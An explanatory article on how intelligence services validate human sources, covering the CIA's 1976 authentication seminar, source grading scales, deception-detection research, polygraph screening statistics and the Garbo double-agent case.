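# Validating human intelligence sources and detecting fabricators

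## How intelligence services check a human source

Human intelligence is information that people secretly pass to an intelligence service, rather than information the service intercepts or photographs. The person who passes it is a source, also called an agent or asset, and the intelligence officer who recruits, meets and directs him is the case officer. Sources usually report on matters that a foreign government or an armed group is hiding, so the service can seldom observe them directly and has to test the person as well as the report. Officers call this work asset validation. It means establishing, and continuing to check, who a source is, what he can know, whom he serves and whether his reports are true. In the 1970s the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) called it authentication.

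In its 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons, a British Committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Butler said that a service must validate a report, by confirming the process that produced it, before anyone weighs its content. The committee thought this vital for human sources. It is rarely an issue with photographs and intercepted signals, though deception remains possible.

### Who handles a report

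A report from a human source is at best second-hand by the time it reaches its reader. The source talks to a case officer, who interprets and often translates his words, then writes them up. If the source heard the information from a friend, the reader gets it third- or fourth-hand. The Committee of Privy Counsellors added that misunderstanding is always possible when someone in the chain does not know the subject. It gave the example of nuclear weapons design, which few case officers can follow without help.

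The CIA's *Seminar on Authentication of Agent Sources of Information* (1976), the record of an internal discussion, describes what each officer involved should contribute to checking a source. The case officer is in direct contact with the source and can see how he lives, hear him hesitate and ask him the same question twice, but also has a stake in the case going well. The headquarters desk officer works from the file, reviews each major step and should notice any check that the case officer has skipped. The reports officer should regularly test the source's reporting for accuracy and value, and should ask before any recruitment whether the candidate could ever supply something the agency needs. One participant, who had worked with over 1,000 agent sources as a reports officer, said he had seldom seen a reports officer with any power over an operations officer in these matters.

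The analyst may know more about the subject than anyone else who handles the report, but less about the source. He can compare the report with everything else on the topic, but it includes only a short description of the source, and the officers at the seminar disagreed about how much more to tell him. Sometimes the rules that protect the source keep the expert from seeing the report at all. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), its published response to Butler, quotes one such finding, that a report that mattered to the government's 2002 dossier on Iraq was never shown to key experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff who could have judged its credibility.

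### Invention, control and honest error

A fabricator invents reports, or embellishes scraps of information and newspaper material and presents them as secret intelligence. A group that does this in quantity, usually for several buyers, is a paper mill. A double agent appears to work for one service while another controls him. If his own service sent him to volunteer, he is a dangle. His controllers let him hand over true information, known as feed material, so that the opponent will believe him. An honest source can also be wrong, because he misheard, believed a friend's boast, or saw a factory and misunderstood what it made.

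These failures leave different traces. A fabricator lacks facts, so he gets details wrong that a man in his supposed job would know without thinking. He is also vague about how he learned things, and his reports tend to follow the questions he has just heard. A double agent has a whole service supplying him with facts, and his name, job and access may all be real. If anything gives him away, it is the pattern of what he leaves out. His secrets are true but old or of little value, and nothing he hands over does his controllers serious harm. An honest source who is mistaken passes every test of character because he has nothing to hide. Officers can find his error only by comparing his report with independent evidence or by tracing the claim back to the person who first made it.

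An honest source can pass on a fabricator's story in good faith, or later be caught by an opposing service and start reporting under its control.

### The checks

The first group of checks covers identity and records. The CIA issues paper circulated before the 1976 seminar lists the usual steps: collect the candidate's biography, examine his documents, ask other agencies and local sources about him, fill in a long personal questionnaire and obtain a provisional approval. But the questionnaire included no question about which authentication steps the officer had completed.

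The service next checks access, meaning a source's real opportunity to learn what he reports. Reagan's *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary for the US Defense Department, separates direct from indirect access and first-hand from second-hand. It also reproduces a military definition under which a person who works where secrets are kept has no access to them if security measures keep him from seeing them. Fabricators exploit this difference between working near secrets and having access to them. The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004), an edited text of the Butler report, includes a related question from the committee, whether the informant knows enough to understand what he claims to be reporting.

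The officer can then question the source. He may ask known-answer questions, which the service can already answer from other information, so a wrong or evasive reply counts against the source. He can also check consistency over time by returning to a subject months later and comparing the two accounts. An invented story is harder to keep consistent than a remembered one, although honest people's memories also change and a rehearsed lie may stay the same. Some services also use a polygraph, which records bodily reactions during questioning.

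Corroboration means support from a second source that does not depend on the first. The CIA paper mentions comparison with other agents' reports, photography and intercepted communications. Independence is hard to establish because one claim can pass through two foreign services and an exile newspaper and then appear to be three confirmations. This is called circular reporting, and an analyst cannot detect it without knowing where each version began.

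In an operational test, the source must do something that others can observe, such as bringing a particular document or keeping to a route while a surveillance team watches. The seminar's participants distinguished tests, which an agent passes or fails, from assessments, which yield only a judgement. Psychological assessment was unpopular. Case officers complained that the psychologists hedged so heavily that the results were close to useless, and the psychologists replied that officers sent them poor data and no clear question. They also disagreed about motive, which some thought too obscure to help and others said showed how a source's reporting would be biased. Butler's committee agreed with the second group and wanted officers to ask how far a wish to please, impress or earn money might distort a report.

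If the checks show that a source is a fabricator, the service can issue a burn notice, which warns other services to withdraw his reports and accept no more from him.

### What a passed check is worth

A check helps only so far as a genuine source and a false one would come through it differently. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the evidence if the source is genuine, divided by the probability of the same evidence if he is not, and it changes the odds by simple multiplication:

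prior odds × likelihood ratio = new odds

In an invented example, an officer thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that a source is genuine rather than a fabricator, and asks him a known-answer question. A genuine source would get it right nine times in ten, and a fabricator, with newspapers and luck, three times in ten. A right answer is therefore three times as likely from a genuine source, and raises the odds to 12 to 1. A wrong answer changes the odds more, because it is seven times as likely from a fabricator (seven chances in ten against one in ten). It lowers the odds to 4 to 7, so the source is now more likely a fabricator than not.

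A double agent, unlike a fabricator, gets the answer from his controllers, so he is right nine times in ten, as often as a genuine source. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds that the source is genuine rather than controlled stay the same however many such questions the officer asks. To tell the two apart, the officer needs evidence that the other side would be very reluctant to supply, such as a report that makes it lose a valuable operation.

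Ratios can be multiplied this way only if each piece of evidence adds something the earlier pieces did not contain. A second report copied from the first has a ratio of 1, however impressive it looks. High odds that a source is genuine also do not mean that his information is likely to be correct.

### Grading the source and the report

Intelligence services rarely write down the odds that a source is reliable or a report is true. Most Western armies grade the source with a letter and the report with a number, a system that goes back to British naval intelligence in the Second World War.

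| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Accuracy of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

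A probably true report from a fairly reliable source is rated C2. Under the US Army manual of 1971, raters based the letter mainly on how often the source's past reports had turned out true, and the number on how likely the report was to be true given all other information. They were to judge the two independently.

Raters mostly did not grade reliability and accuracy independently. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an Army field exercise reported by Baker, McKendry and Mace in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports carried any grades. Of the grades given, 87% paired a letter with its matching number (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course gave grades that differed from the school's own answers about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% of the time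 on accuracy. A flow chart meant to guide them did not improve their grading.

Samet's own study used 37 Army captains close to finishing their intelligence training. Among other tasks, they picked the report more likely to be true in each of 100 pairs with different grades, and assigned a probability to each grade and combination of grades. They repeated the tasks two weeks later. About a quarter treated the two scales as independent, while the rest expected a report with a good letter to have a good number too. When the two grades conflicted, the number influenced them much more than the letter. Each captain's answers were fairly consistent, but the probabilities varied widely between captains, so one officer's "probably true" could mean something else to the officer reading it.

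Linking the two grades is reasonable because a source who is usually right is, other things being equal, more likely to be right this time. But if the rater lets the letter influence the number and the reader then counts both, the reader uses one piece of evidence twice. Validation also depends most on grades in which the letter and number diverge. An A5, a trusted source with an improbable story, should lead someone to re-examine the source, but such grades were scarce in the field exercise. Grade 1 has a separate weakness. Samet noted that a few sources can confirm one another in something highly improbable, and circular reporting would also receive a 1.

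Samet suggested replacing the pair with a single probability that the report is true, based on all the evidence, including the source's measured record. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) takes a similar approach, developing a formal procedure in which the evaluator starts with the credibility of the content and then revises it according to the reliability of the source. Neither remedy works against a double agent whose controllers give him good feed material so that he builds up an excellent record.

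### The CIA's 1976 seminar

The seminar is the clearest evidence of how working officers regarded all this. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, the agency's in-house research programme, gathered some 35 officers for an afternoon. Most came from the Directorate of Operations, which runs agents, and a few from the medical, technical and security offices. They met to discuss whether the directorate needed common criteria for authenticating a source.

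The participants firmly opposed set criteria, which they thought would be too restrictive because cases differ so much. The issues paper had offered evidence on both sides. One article in the agency's journal found striking parallels between the needs and complaints of a German and a Korean agent, while three others, on recruiting a Soviet, a Chinese and a Libyan, described quite different problems. In Vietnam, the CIA had done its most detailed work on authentication, fitted to local conditions, and still took on agents who later proved to be fabricators. This seems to count against rules, but it is limited evidence because the paper doesn't estimate how many more fabricators would have got through without that work. The East Asia Division adopted the core of the Vietnam scheme in 1973 and was the only division with a formal process. Some participants thought a full list of optional steps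 would be useful for training.

Most of the participants agreed that "there is really no such thing as an authenticated source." Checking continues for as long as the agent is in use. Training fell well short of that principle. New case officers got a two-hour block on basic testing, and the agency had no written doctrine that set out the steps in a logical order. Highly placed foreigners who helped as friends, without a contract, may have received less checking than their reports called for, though the participants thought such people might be a growing share of the agency's sources.

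Much of the discussion concerned rewards. Some participants believed that the system favoured the number of recruitments, and of reports from them, over quality. Strict checks might ruin a promising case, and an officer's fear of this could be the "opening wedge" for fabrication. The issues paper included harsher complaints that officers skipped or even falsified authentication steps, that nobody wrote firm doubts about a potential recruit into a contact report, and that the best agents had not come from the officers with the most recruitments. The paper presented these as charges for debate and gave no figures. Still, such rewards could plausibly discourage checking, because the officer best placed to notice that a source was false also gained most if the source was genuine.

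According to the paper, some agents are apparently fabricators from the outset, but most seem to start inventing only after they lose their access or run out of information. The paper raises the questions of whether this pattern is real and whether the agency caused it by pressing agents for information they could not get, after training them well enough to make an invention convincing. The seminar traced part of the pressure to recruitment. If nobody asks beforehand what a candidate can supply, headquarters ends up sending demands the agent cannot meet, and he may be afraid to admit it.

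If most fabricators start out as genuine sources, even a thorough check at recruitment will miss them. The time to check again is when a source changes jobs, retires or falls out of favour but keeps reporting at the same rate. The CIA paper says that case officers seemed to catch most fabrications through their dealings with the agent, while analysts reading the reports caught few. It does not establish whether the reports contained no clues or nobody was looking for them.

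### Practice since then

Intelligence services publish little about their current methods, and most of what is known comes from inquiries into failures. Butler's committee found that so many reports from human sources on Iraq had come into serious doubt partly because validation procedures were weakly applied and had too few resources. It also held that validation must include a separate auditing element that can judge a case regardless of how valuable its intelligence seems. The UK Government replied in 2005 that the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) had appointed a full-time senior officer to oversee the quality of reporting and the evaluation of sources, and that the agencies had standardised the terms they use to describe sources.

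In the United States, President Bush decided in the same year that the CIA's validation procedures would be the model for other collectors of human intelligence, according to an article by the former CIA officer Christopher Burgess on the news site ClearanceJobs. After reviewing the FBI's handling of its asset Katrina Leung, the Justice Department's inspector general recommended that agents keep every red flag and anomaly about an asset in one subsection of the file, and that supervisors sign to confirm they had read it and explain any decision not to act. Such a rule addresses the silence that the 1976 officers had complained about.

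The old complaint came back in October 2021, when a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald described a top-secret CIA cable warning every station and base. People familiar with the cable said the agency's counterintelligence centre had studied dozens of cases from the previous several years in which rival services had killed, arrested or most likely compromised foreign informants. The cable blamed poor tradecraft, too much trust in sources and haste in recruiting, among other things, and called the attitude "mission over security". Former officials told the paper that case officers earn promotion by recruiting informants, and typically not by discovering that one works for another country.

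Bad vetting does not account for all the losses. Many of these informants were presumably genuine, and the article also cites facial recognition, hacking and a breach of the CIA's covert communications system as causes. But an opponent who finds a genuine source can turn him instead of arresting him, and the agency acknowledged in the cable that it did not fully know how often that had happened.

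In *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?*, Ehrman (2024), a retired CIA analyst who has worked on dozens of cases, writes that the agency leaves much of its daily counterintelligence work to people on short assignments, who move on before they know their subject. He writes that experienced officers could have prevented or at least reduced the damage of the past decade. He also retracts his opinion of 30 years that double agents give away too much to be worth running. He has since seen enough cases, many with the CIA as the victim, to think that a good double agent is devastating. *Beautiful in Another Context* (2025), a history of one such Soviet operation, helps explain why. A service that tailors its double agent well can manipulate the checks that the other side uses to validate him.

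## Known-answer questions, repeated interviews and the polygraph

Intelligence services have published very little about the effectiveness of known-answer questions, repeated interviews and polygraph tests on their own sources. The best evidence comes from psychologists, who have spent decades asking volunteers to lie or tell the truth and counting how often other people can tell which.

### How a known-answer question works

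A known-answer question is useful only if a genuine source would probably know the answer and an impostor would find it hard to look up or guess. It must also sound like ordinary curiosity, because a fabricator who realises he is being tested can claim to have forgotten, and an honest source may take offence. The service needs to be sure of its own answer, since an honest source will fail the test if that answer came from an earlier fabricator. Every question also reveals a little of what the service knows, which matters if the source is reporting to someone else.

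Suppose a man says he kept the accounts at a naval shipyard until last spring. The service has learned from a former employee that a burst pipe closed the canteen for the whole previous winter and the staff ate in the drawing office instead. No newspaper reported it. While chatting with the man about working conditions, the officer asks where he usually had lunch that winter. The percentages below are the officer's guesses at how often each kind of person would give each answer. As in the earlier example, the officer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the man is genuine.

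| Answer | Genuine accountant | Fabricator | Likelihood ratio | New odds that he is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drawing office (right) | 70% | 10% | 7 | 28 to 1 |
| "I don't remember" | 20% | 30% | 2/3 | 8 to 3 |
| The canteen (wrong) | 10% | 60% | 1/6 | 2 to 3 |

The right answer is good evidence that the man worked at the yard, or at least knows someone who did. It does not show that he saw the accounts or that his claims about submarines are true. The wrong answer is strong evidence against him but not proof, since a genuine accountant might misremember which winter it was. The officer would want to ask more about that winter before drawing a conclusion.

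"I don't remember" means little here because people forget where they ate, but it would mean a great deal if the officer had asked for the name of the man's head of department. Perhaps 1 in 100 genuine accountants would have forgotten the name, while 30 in 100 fabricators would claim to have forgotten it because they never knew it. The odds that the man is genuine would then fall from 4:1 to 2:15. *Outsmarting the Liars*, by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, says that in interviews generally, a failure to remember is suspicious when the question concerns a central part of the story. A careful fabricator will often claim to have forgotten, so the officer should also look at what he claims to forget. If the man remembers everything that was in the newspapers and forgets most of what was not, the pattern is evidence of fabrication even though each gap has an innocent explanation.

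Known-answer questions cannot distinguish a genuine source from a double agent whose controllers supply the answers. This limited what the CIA could learn from the test questions it put to GTPROLOGUE, a KGB officer who volunteered to the agency in the late 1980s.

### Judging people by their manner

An officer who meets a source face to face also forms an impression of whether the source is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged, without special training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages from 16 different speakers. A typical message lasted under a minute, and usually half the messages were lies.

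The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the truths and spotted 47% of the lies, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to believe a true statement as a false one. If an officer did no better than these judges, a good impression of the source would raise the odds that the source is honest from, say, 4 to 1 to a little under 5 to 1. Even the most successful group of judges in the literature averaged 73%.

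Seeing the speaker as well as hearing him barely improved judges' accuracy. Judges were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. Speakers who had a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest, whether or not they were lying. On silent video, judges classed 54% of unmotivated speakers as truthful, but only 47% of motivated ones. An honest source who fears what will happen if the officer rejects him may well look like a liar.

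These judges were strangers to the speakers, while a case officer may know a source for years. Some experiments came a little closer to this by letting judges observe a speaker first, which raised their accuracy from 52% to 56%. Across the wider set of studies, judges were also more likely to believe speakers they had already seen. Familiarity seems to increase trust as well as accuracy, and the extra trust is a disadvantage when the source is false.

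Professional experience does not seem to help much either. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, Hartwig's 2005 doctoral thesis from Gothenburg, 30 criminal investigators with an average of nearly 22 years in the police questioned students, some of whom had taken part in a staged drug deal. The investigators could ask whatever they liked. They judged 56.7% of the students correctly, which was not significantly better than chance, and did exactly as well when they watched a colleague's interview on video. Hartwig discusses lack of feedback as one possible explanation. A customs officer who waves a traveller through never finds out whether the suitcase held contraband, and case officers often don't find out whether a source lied.

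Nearly all of this research used equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines this in a reanalysis of the same data. In practice, the proportion of lies strongly affects how often an accusation is right. If 900 of 1,000 statements were true and the judges' hit rates stayed the same, they would correctly identify 47 of the 100 lies but wrongly reject 351 of the truths, so only about one accusation in eight would be right.

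In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (2026), which replicated and extended a 2017 study, 246 people listed the signs they thought revealed a lie and then judged whether autobiographical statements were true or false. Those with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were better at recognising the true statements, but no better at recognising the lies.

### Holding back the evidence

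Interviewers detect lies much better when they have some independent evidence and withhold it at first. In one of Hartwig's experiments, some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop, while others had to touch the same briefcase during an innocent errand. Witness reports and fingerprints therefore pointed to all of them. The interviewer revealed this evidence at either the start or the end of the interview, and other students watched the recordings and judged who was lying.

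Observers of the late-disclosure interviews judged correctly about 61% of the time, against about 42% for observers of the early-disclosure interviews. (Hartwig's abstract and main text give slightly different figures for this experiment.) When interviewers disclosed the evidence first, the thieves fitted their stories to it, and their accounts matched it as well as the innocent suspects' accounts did. When interviewers disclosed it last, the innocent suspects had usually already mentioned the shop and the briefcase, while the thieves had left them out or denied them.

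Hartwig then turned this into a teachable method called the strategic use of evidence. Half of 82 police trainees took a session of about three hours, where they learned to pick out the incriminating facts in a case file and to begin by asking for a free account. They then asked specific questions about each fact without revealing that they knew it. For instance, if a witness had seen the suspect's car near the scene, the interviewer would ask the suspect whether he owned a car, what it looked like, whether he had used it that day and where he had driven. The interviewer would mention the witness only after those questions.

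Each trainee then interviewed one student who was either guilty or innocent of a staged theft. The trained interviewers judged 85.4% of the students correctly and the untrained ones 56.1%. The trained group believed 85% of the innocent students and 14% of the guilty ones, so their verdict of "truthful" had a likelihood ratio of about 6. The untrained group believed 57% of the innocent and 45% of the guilty, a ratio of about 1.3.

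This is a very large effect for three hours of teaching, but it comes from only 41 interviews in each group. The trained group got 35 right and the untrained group 23. With so few interviews, the true rate for trained interviewers could plausibly be between about 72% and 93%. *Scientific Interrogation* (2025), a review of the technique, still cites the 85.4% figure two decades later.

The method makes lying difficult because the liar doesn't know what evidence the interviewer has. If he admits to being in the shop, he may incriminate himself, and if he denies it, he may contradict a witness. Most innocent people don't see this problem. When Hartwig asked the students afterwards, 61% of the liars said they had gone in with a strategy, compared with 38% of the truth-tellers. The most common approach among the truth-tellers was to describe what had happened, and many believed their innocence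 would show.

The same order of questions would work for checking a source's report. Suppose a source claims to have met a colonel in the capital on a Tuesday, and the service has an airline record that puts the colonel abroad all week. If the officer begins with the record, the source can say he must have mixed up the dates. If the officer first gets him to describe the whole week, including who arranged the meeting and what he did the next day, that excuse becomes much harder to use. The officer can do this only once with each piece of evidence. If the source is a double agent, his controllers also learn that the service can read airline records.

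### Why a rehearsed story stays consistent

One of the oldest checks on a source is to ask again about a subject already covered, on the belief that liars contradict themselves. The Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall argued around 2000 that honest people could easily contradict themselves more. They reasoned that a liar memorises his story and repeats it because he knows he must keep it straight, while an honest person reconstructs the event from memory each time, so some details drop out and others come back.

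In an experiment published in 2002, people watched a staged violent incident and gave three interviews over 11 days. Half of them lied to protect the attackers. None of the accounts the researchers analysed contained an outright contradiction, and the liars repeated and dropped about the same share of details as the truth-tellers. The liars added more new details in the later interviews, but in a follow-up the next year the truth-tellers added more.

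That follow-up used pairs of people who had eaten lunch together or were pretending they had, and partners' accounts agreed more in the lying pairs than in the honest ones. Wagenaar and Dalderop had found the same thing in 1994 with six pairs who visited a zoo and six who made up a visit. Two sources whose accounts match closely may have prepared them together.

*What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines this research in four meta-analyses, covering 52 studies and about 4,370 participants. Its effect sizes are the differences between the average scores of liars and truth-tellers, in standard deviations. The last column of the table below converts each one into the chance that a randomly chosen truth-teller is more consistent than a randomly chosen liar, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

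| What the researchers compared | Difference | Chance that the truth-teller is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| Statements by one person at different times | 0.05 | 51% |
| Statements by members of a group | 0.39 (not significant) | 61% |
| A statement with outside evidence | 1.38 | 84% |

For repeated statements by one person, the data favoured no difference over some difference by nearly ten to one. The small effect within single statements was fragile and came mainly from rare contradictions. Comparing a statement with outside evidence was far more informative, especially when the interviewer disclosed the evidence late or gradually. An officer with an hour to review an old report would probably learn more by checking it against evidence the source did not supply than by asking him to repeat the story.

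Some experiments have found larger differences when the second interview is unlike the first. In *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, a Gothenburg thesis, 150 people described two events freely and later either described them again or answered specific questions about them. The liars repeated fewer details from one interview to the next. CREST's *When does inconsistency matter*, a British guide for interviewers, says that ordinary memory produces some inconsistencies, but that others deserve a closer look.

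These experiments don't cover the harder case of a long-running source. A fabricator who has filed a hundred reports over five years has to remember which invented sub-agent was posted where, while a student in the experiments has to remember only one lunch. The fabricator may eventually slip, although he can keep notes to help him stay consistent.

### Unexpected questions and drawings

Rehearsal helps only with the questions a liar expects. Vrij, Granhag and their co-authors tested this with pairs of people who had either had lunch together at a restaurant or were pretending they had. All the pairs had time to prepare, and the interviewer questioned each person separately. Their answers about what they had done in the restaurant gave no useful indication of who was lying. The interviewer then asked where the nearest other diners had been sitting and who had finished eating first, and had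 each person sketch the room. The pairs had not expected the spatial questions or the request for a sketch, and the liars' responses to these matched less well than those of the honest pairs.

Vrij and colleagues report that this correctly classified up to 80% of the pairs. *Say it draw it act it*, by the law firm Bennett & Bennett, reports that the questions about space identified 80% of the liars but only 60% of the truth-tellers, while the drawings identified 75% of the liars and 80% of the truth-tellers. The drawings were the better test overall because they misclassified fewer truth-tellers as liars.

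A second experiment is more relevant to whether a source has the access he claims. Some participants talked about their real jobs and others about jobs they only pretended to have. Both groups described their offices in equal detail, but the liars drew theirs in less detail. Somebody describing a room can mention a filing cabinet without saying where it stands, but to draw it he has to decide where to put it. An officer who doubts that a source has ever been inside a ministry could ask him to draw the corridor outside his office.

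The researchers also sent 31 people on a mock mission to collect a decoder from another "agent". Afterwards, each person described and drew the place where this had happened, but the liars substituted a different place. Of the 15 truth-tellers, 12 included the other agent in the drawing, compared with 2 of the 16 liars. In their verbal descriptions, 8 truth-tellers and 2 liars mentioned him. The liars had apparently pictured a place but not anything happening there. The difference is striking, but the sample was very small.

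Unexpected questions work because the person has not prepared an answer. Researchers test AI models in a similar way when they rephrase a question to see whether the answer changes. With a human source, the surprise wears off, because he can memorise a sketch of a corridor once he has drawn it and warn colleagues who are due for an interview.

Another technique is aimed at loyalty, which the restaurant questions cannot test. The interviewer asks a person why he holds his stated opinion, then asks him to argue against it. People can usually say more in favour of what they really believe. In an experiment on subjects that included the war in Afghanistan, truth-tellers gave longer answers when defending their stated view, while liars' two answers were about equally long. Using this difference, the researchers correctly classified 75% of the truth-tellers and 78% of the liars. Vrij and colleagues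 had in mind the source who killed seven CIA personnel in Afghanistan with a suicide bomb. The technique would be much less useful against a double agent working for money or under threat, who might hold exactly the opinions he professes.

### The polygraph and the 10,000 employees

A polygraph examiner uses charts of heart rate and other bodily processes to judge whether a person is lying. But no bodily reaction is unique to lying. Fear of being disbelieved produces the same changes in an honest person, and so can anxiety about the test.

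The fullest public assessment is *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which a US National Research Council committee wrote for the Department of Energy. It called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". From 57 studies, it concluded that tests about a specific incident, with questions such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", can tell lies from truth well above chance but well below perfection, at least when people have no training in beating them. Screening relies on broader questions, such as whether a person has ever revealed classified information, and an honest employee may not be sure what counts. The committee thought screening was almost certainly less accurate.

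The committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning a 90% chance that a randomly chosen liar gives a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truth-teller. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Assuming 0.90 was generous, because the median in 52 sets of laboratory data was 0.86 and the committee expected real-world results to be worse. Examiners can choose the threshold for failing, and the committee calculated results for two thresholds.

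| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

At the sensitive setting, the test catches 80% of the spies and wrongly fails 16% of everyone else. With 10 spies and 9,990 innocent employees, 8 spies and about 1,600 innocent people fail. That makes 1,606 failures in total, of which only about one in 200 is a spy. A spy is five times as likely as an innocent employee to fail, but the odds that an employee was a spy were 1 to 999 before the test, so failing raises them only to about 1 to 200.

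The strict setting clears nearly all the innocent employees, but it also clears 8 of the 10 spies. It classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, but an examiner who passed everyone without using the polygraph would be right 99.9% of the time.

The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for the department to rely on in screening employees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department's screening programme later shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500.

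A failed polygraph test is more likely to be correct when false people are common, as they may be among secret sources. If 20 of 100 sources are false, matching the 4 to 1 odds used earlier, 16 of the false sources and about 13 of the genuine ones would fail at the same sensitive setting. A source who failed would then be slightly more likely to be false than genuine, and one who passed would have a 94% chance of being genuine. These results would be useful if the error rates held for a source facing a foreign intelligence service through an interpreter.

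There are good reasons to doubt that they would. The people most worth catching are also the most likely to have had training. The National Research Council noted that a person can deliberately alter every reaction the machine records, by physical or mental means, and that in some laboratory conditions this lets liars pass. It did not know whether they could also fool an examiner who was looking for such tricks. Cuban double agents whom a defector exposed in 1987 had passed CIA polygraphs. If a trained double agent passes as often as a genuine source does, a pass is no evidence either way. It can still do harm if the service stops looking because of it, a danger the Council also raised.

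The committee did see some uses for the polygraph. People who believe it works may confess before or during the test, or never apply for a sensitive job. The committee advised treating a failed screening test only as a reason for further investigation. Doctors use imperfect screening tests in the same way, but they generally have a better test to give next, and the committee found no such follow-up for the polygraph. A case officer may have a better follow-up than a security department does, because a source's reports sometimes contain claims that the service can check.

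### Agents who have the true answers

Most of the liars in these experiments were students whom a researcher had asked to lie. They had little time to prepare and little to lose if they failed. A trained agent has a great deal at stake and months to prepare, and it is hard to say which way these differences bias the results. In Bond and DePaulo's direct comparisons, lies by people with more at stake were slightly easier to detect, though comparisons between separate studies did not show this. Lies that people had prepared were slightly harder to detect.

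A source may also have read the research. An intelligence service that knows of the unexpected-question technique can have its agent practise drawing his office, or send him to eat in the restaurant he will describe. This weakens the suggestion by Vrij and colleagues that unexpected questions should be immune to countermeasures because people can't prepare for what they don't anticipate.

A bigger limitation is that the restaurant and office experiments tested only outright inventions. Hartwig distinguishes these from distortions and from concealments, in which the liar leaves something out. Fabricators mostly invent, so these methods should be some help in finding them. They may help less with a double agent, who may have a real office to draw and real colleagues to describe, and conceal only his relationship with his controllers.

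Holding back evidence could still work against a double agent if the evidence concerns his relationship with the opposing service. If a surveillance team has seen a source enter a building that the service uses, the officer can ask him, among other questions, how he spent that evening. A genuine source with an innocent reason for the visit would probably mention it, while a double agent would have to decide whether to admit to it without knowing that anyone saw him.

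## Garbo and what a record of true reports proves

During the Second World War, Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard from Barcelona, deceived German intelligence in two ways. In 1941 he was a fabricator in Lisbon, inventing reports that he pretended to send from Britain. From April 1942 he was a double agent in London, where the British security service, MI5, gave him the codename Garbo and supplied him with facts. The Germans trusted him in both periods, and in June 1944 they believed his most important lie.

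Most of the evidence comes from the British side. *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (Masterman, 1972) is a report that Masterman wrote for MI5 in 1945 from its own files. He was an Oxford historian who had helped to run the double agents, so he was describing his own organisation's success, but he could also draw on German messages that the British had decrypted or captured.

### Invented reports from Lisbon

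Pujol wanted to spy for Britain. According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, British officials in Madrid and Lisbon turned him away three times. He then went to the Germans, reasoning that the British would value him more once Germany had recruited him. He told the Germans that he was a pro-Nazi Spanish official about to travel to London, and forged a diplomatic document to support the story. In July 1941 he left Madrid with secret ink, money and a list of questions to answer.

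He went only as far as Lisbon. For nine months he wrote letters about a country he had never seen, using a guidebook, a map, an old railway timetable and whatever he could find in libraries and bookshops. When the timetable showed a line was busy, he reported new barbed wire and camouflaged pillboxes along it. After the Germans asked whether armoured units were moving south through Hertfordshire and Bedfordshire, he reported such units moving south through Guildford. He also invented three sub-agents, who supposedly sent him news from Glasgow, Liverpool and the west of England.

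Some of his mistakes would have been obvious to anyone who had lived in Britain. He wrote that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, and his sub-agents' expenses made no sense because he could not convert pence into shillings. One known-answer question about the price of lunch might have exposed him. According to *Double Cross*, an article in the London Review of Books, codebreakers at Bletchley Park who were intercepting German messages about his reports concluded that the unknown spy was "eccentric and innumerate, or a fraud, or mad".

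Early in 1942 the Germans made elaborate preparations to intercept a large convoy that Pujol had invented, supposedly sailing from Liverpool to Malta. They seem to have kept trusting him when it failed to appear, so a fabricator can evidently keep a good reputation if the people he reports to forgive reports that turn out to be wrong.

### The facts MI5 let him send

The British finally brought Pujol to London in April 1942. There, he and his Spanish-speaking case officer, Tomás Harris, expanded the three sub-agents into a network of 27 imaginary people, including an indiscreet American sergeant and a Welsh nationalist in Swansea. By August 1944 the Germans had received about 400 secret letters and 2,000 long wireless messages from the network, and had paid about £20,000 for them.

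MI5 could not decide alone which military facts to give the enemy, so in January 1941 British intelligence set up the Twenty Committee, named as a pun on the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. The committee met every week and weighed the damage a true fact might do against how much it would raise the agent's credibility. It also compared different agents' reports, which had to avoid contradicting each other on anything the Germans could check but would also look suspicious if they agreed too closely.

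The agents did some real spying to make their reports convincing. If the Germans asked about factories in Wolverhampton, MI5 tried to send the agent or a substitute there to find out what he could without attracting attention. His report then had the right local details and left out what a nervous spy would have missed.

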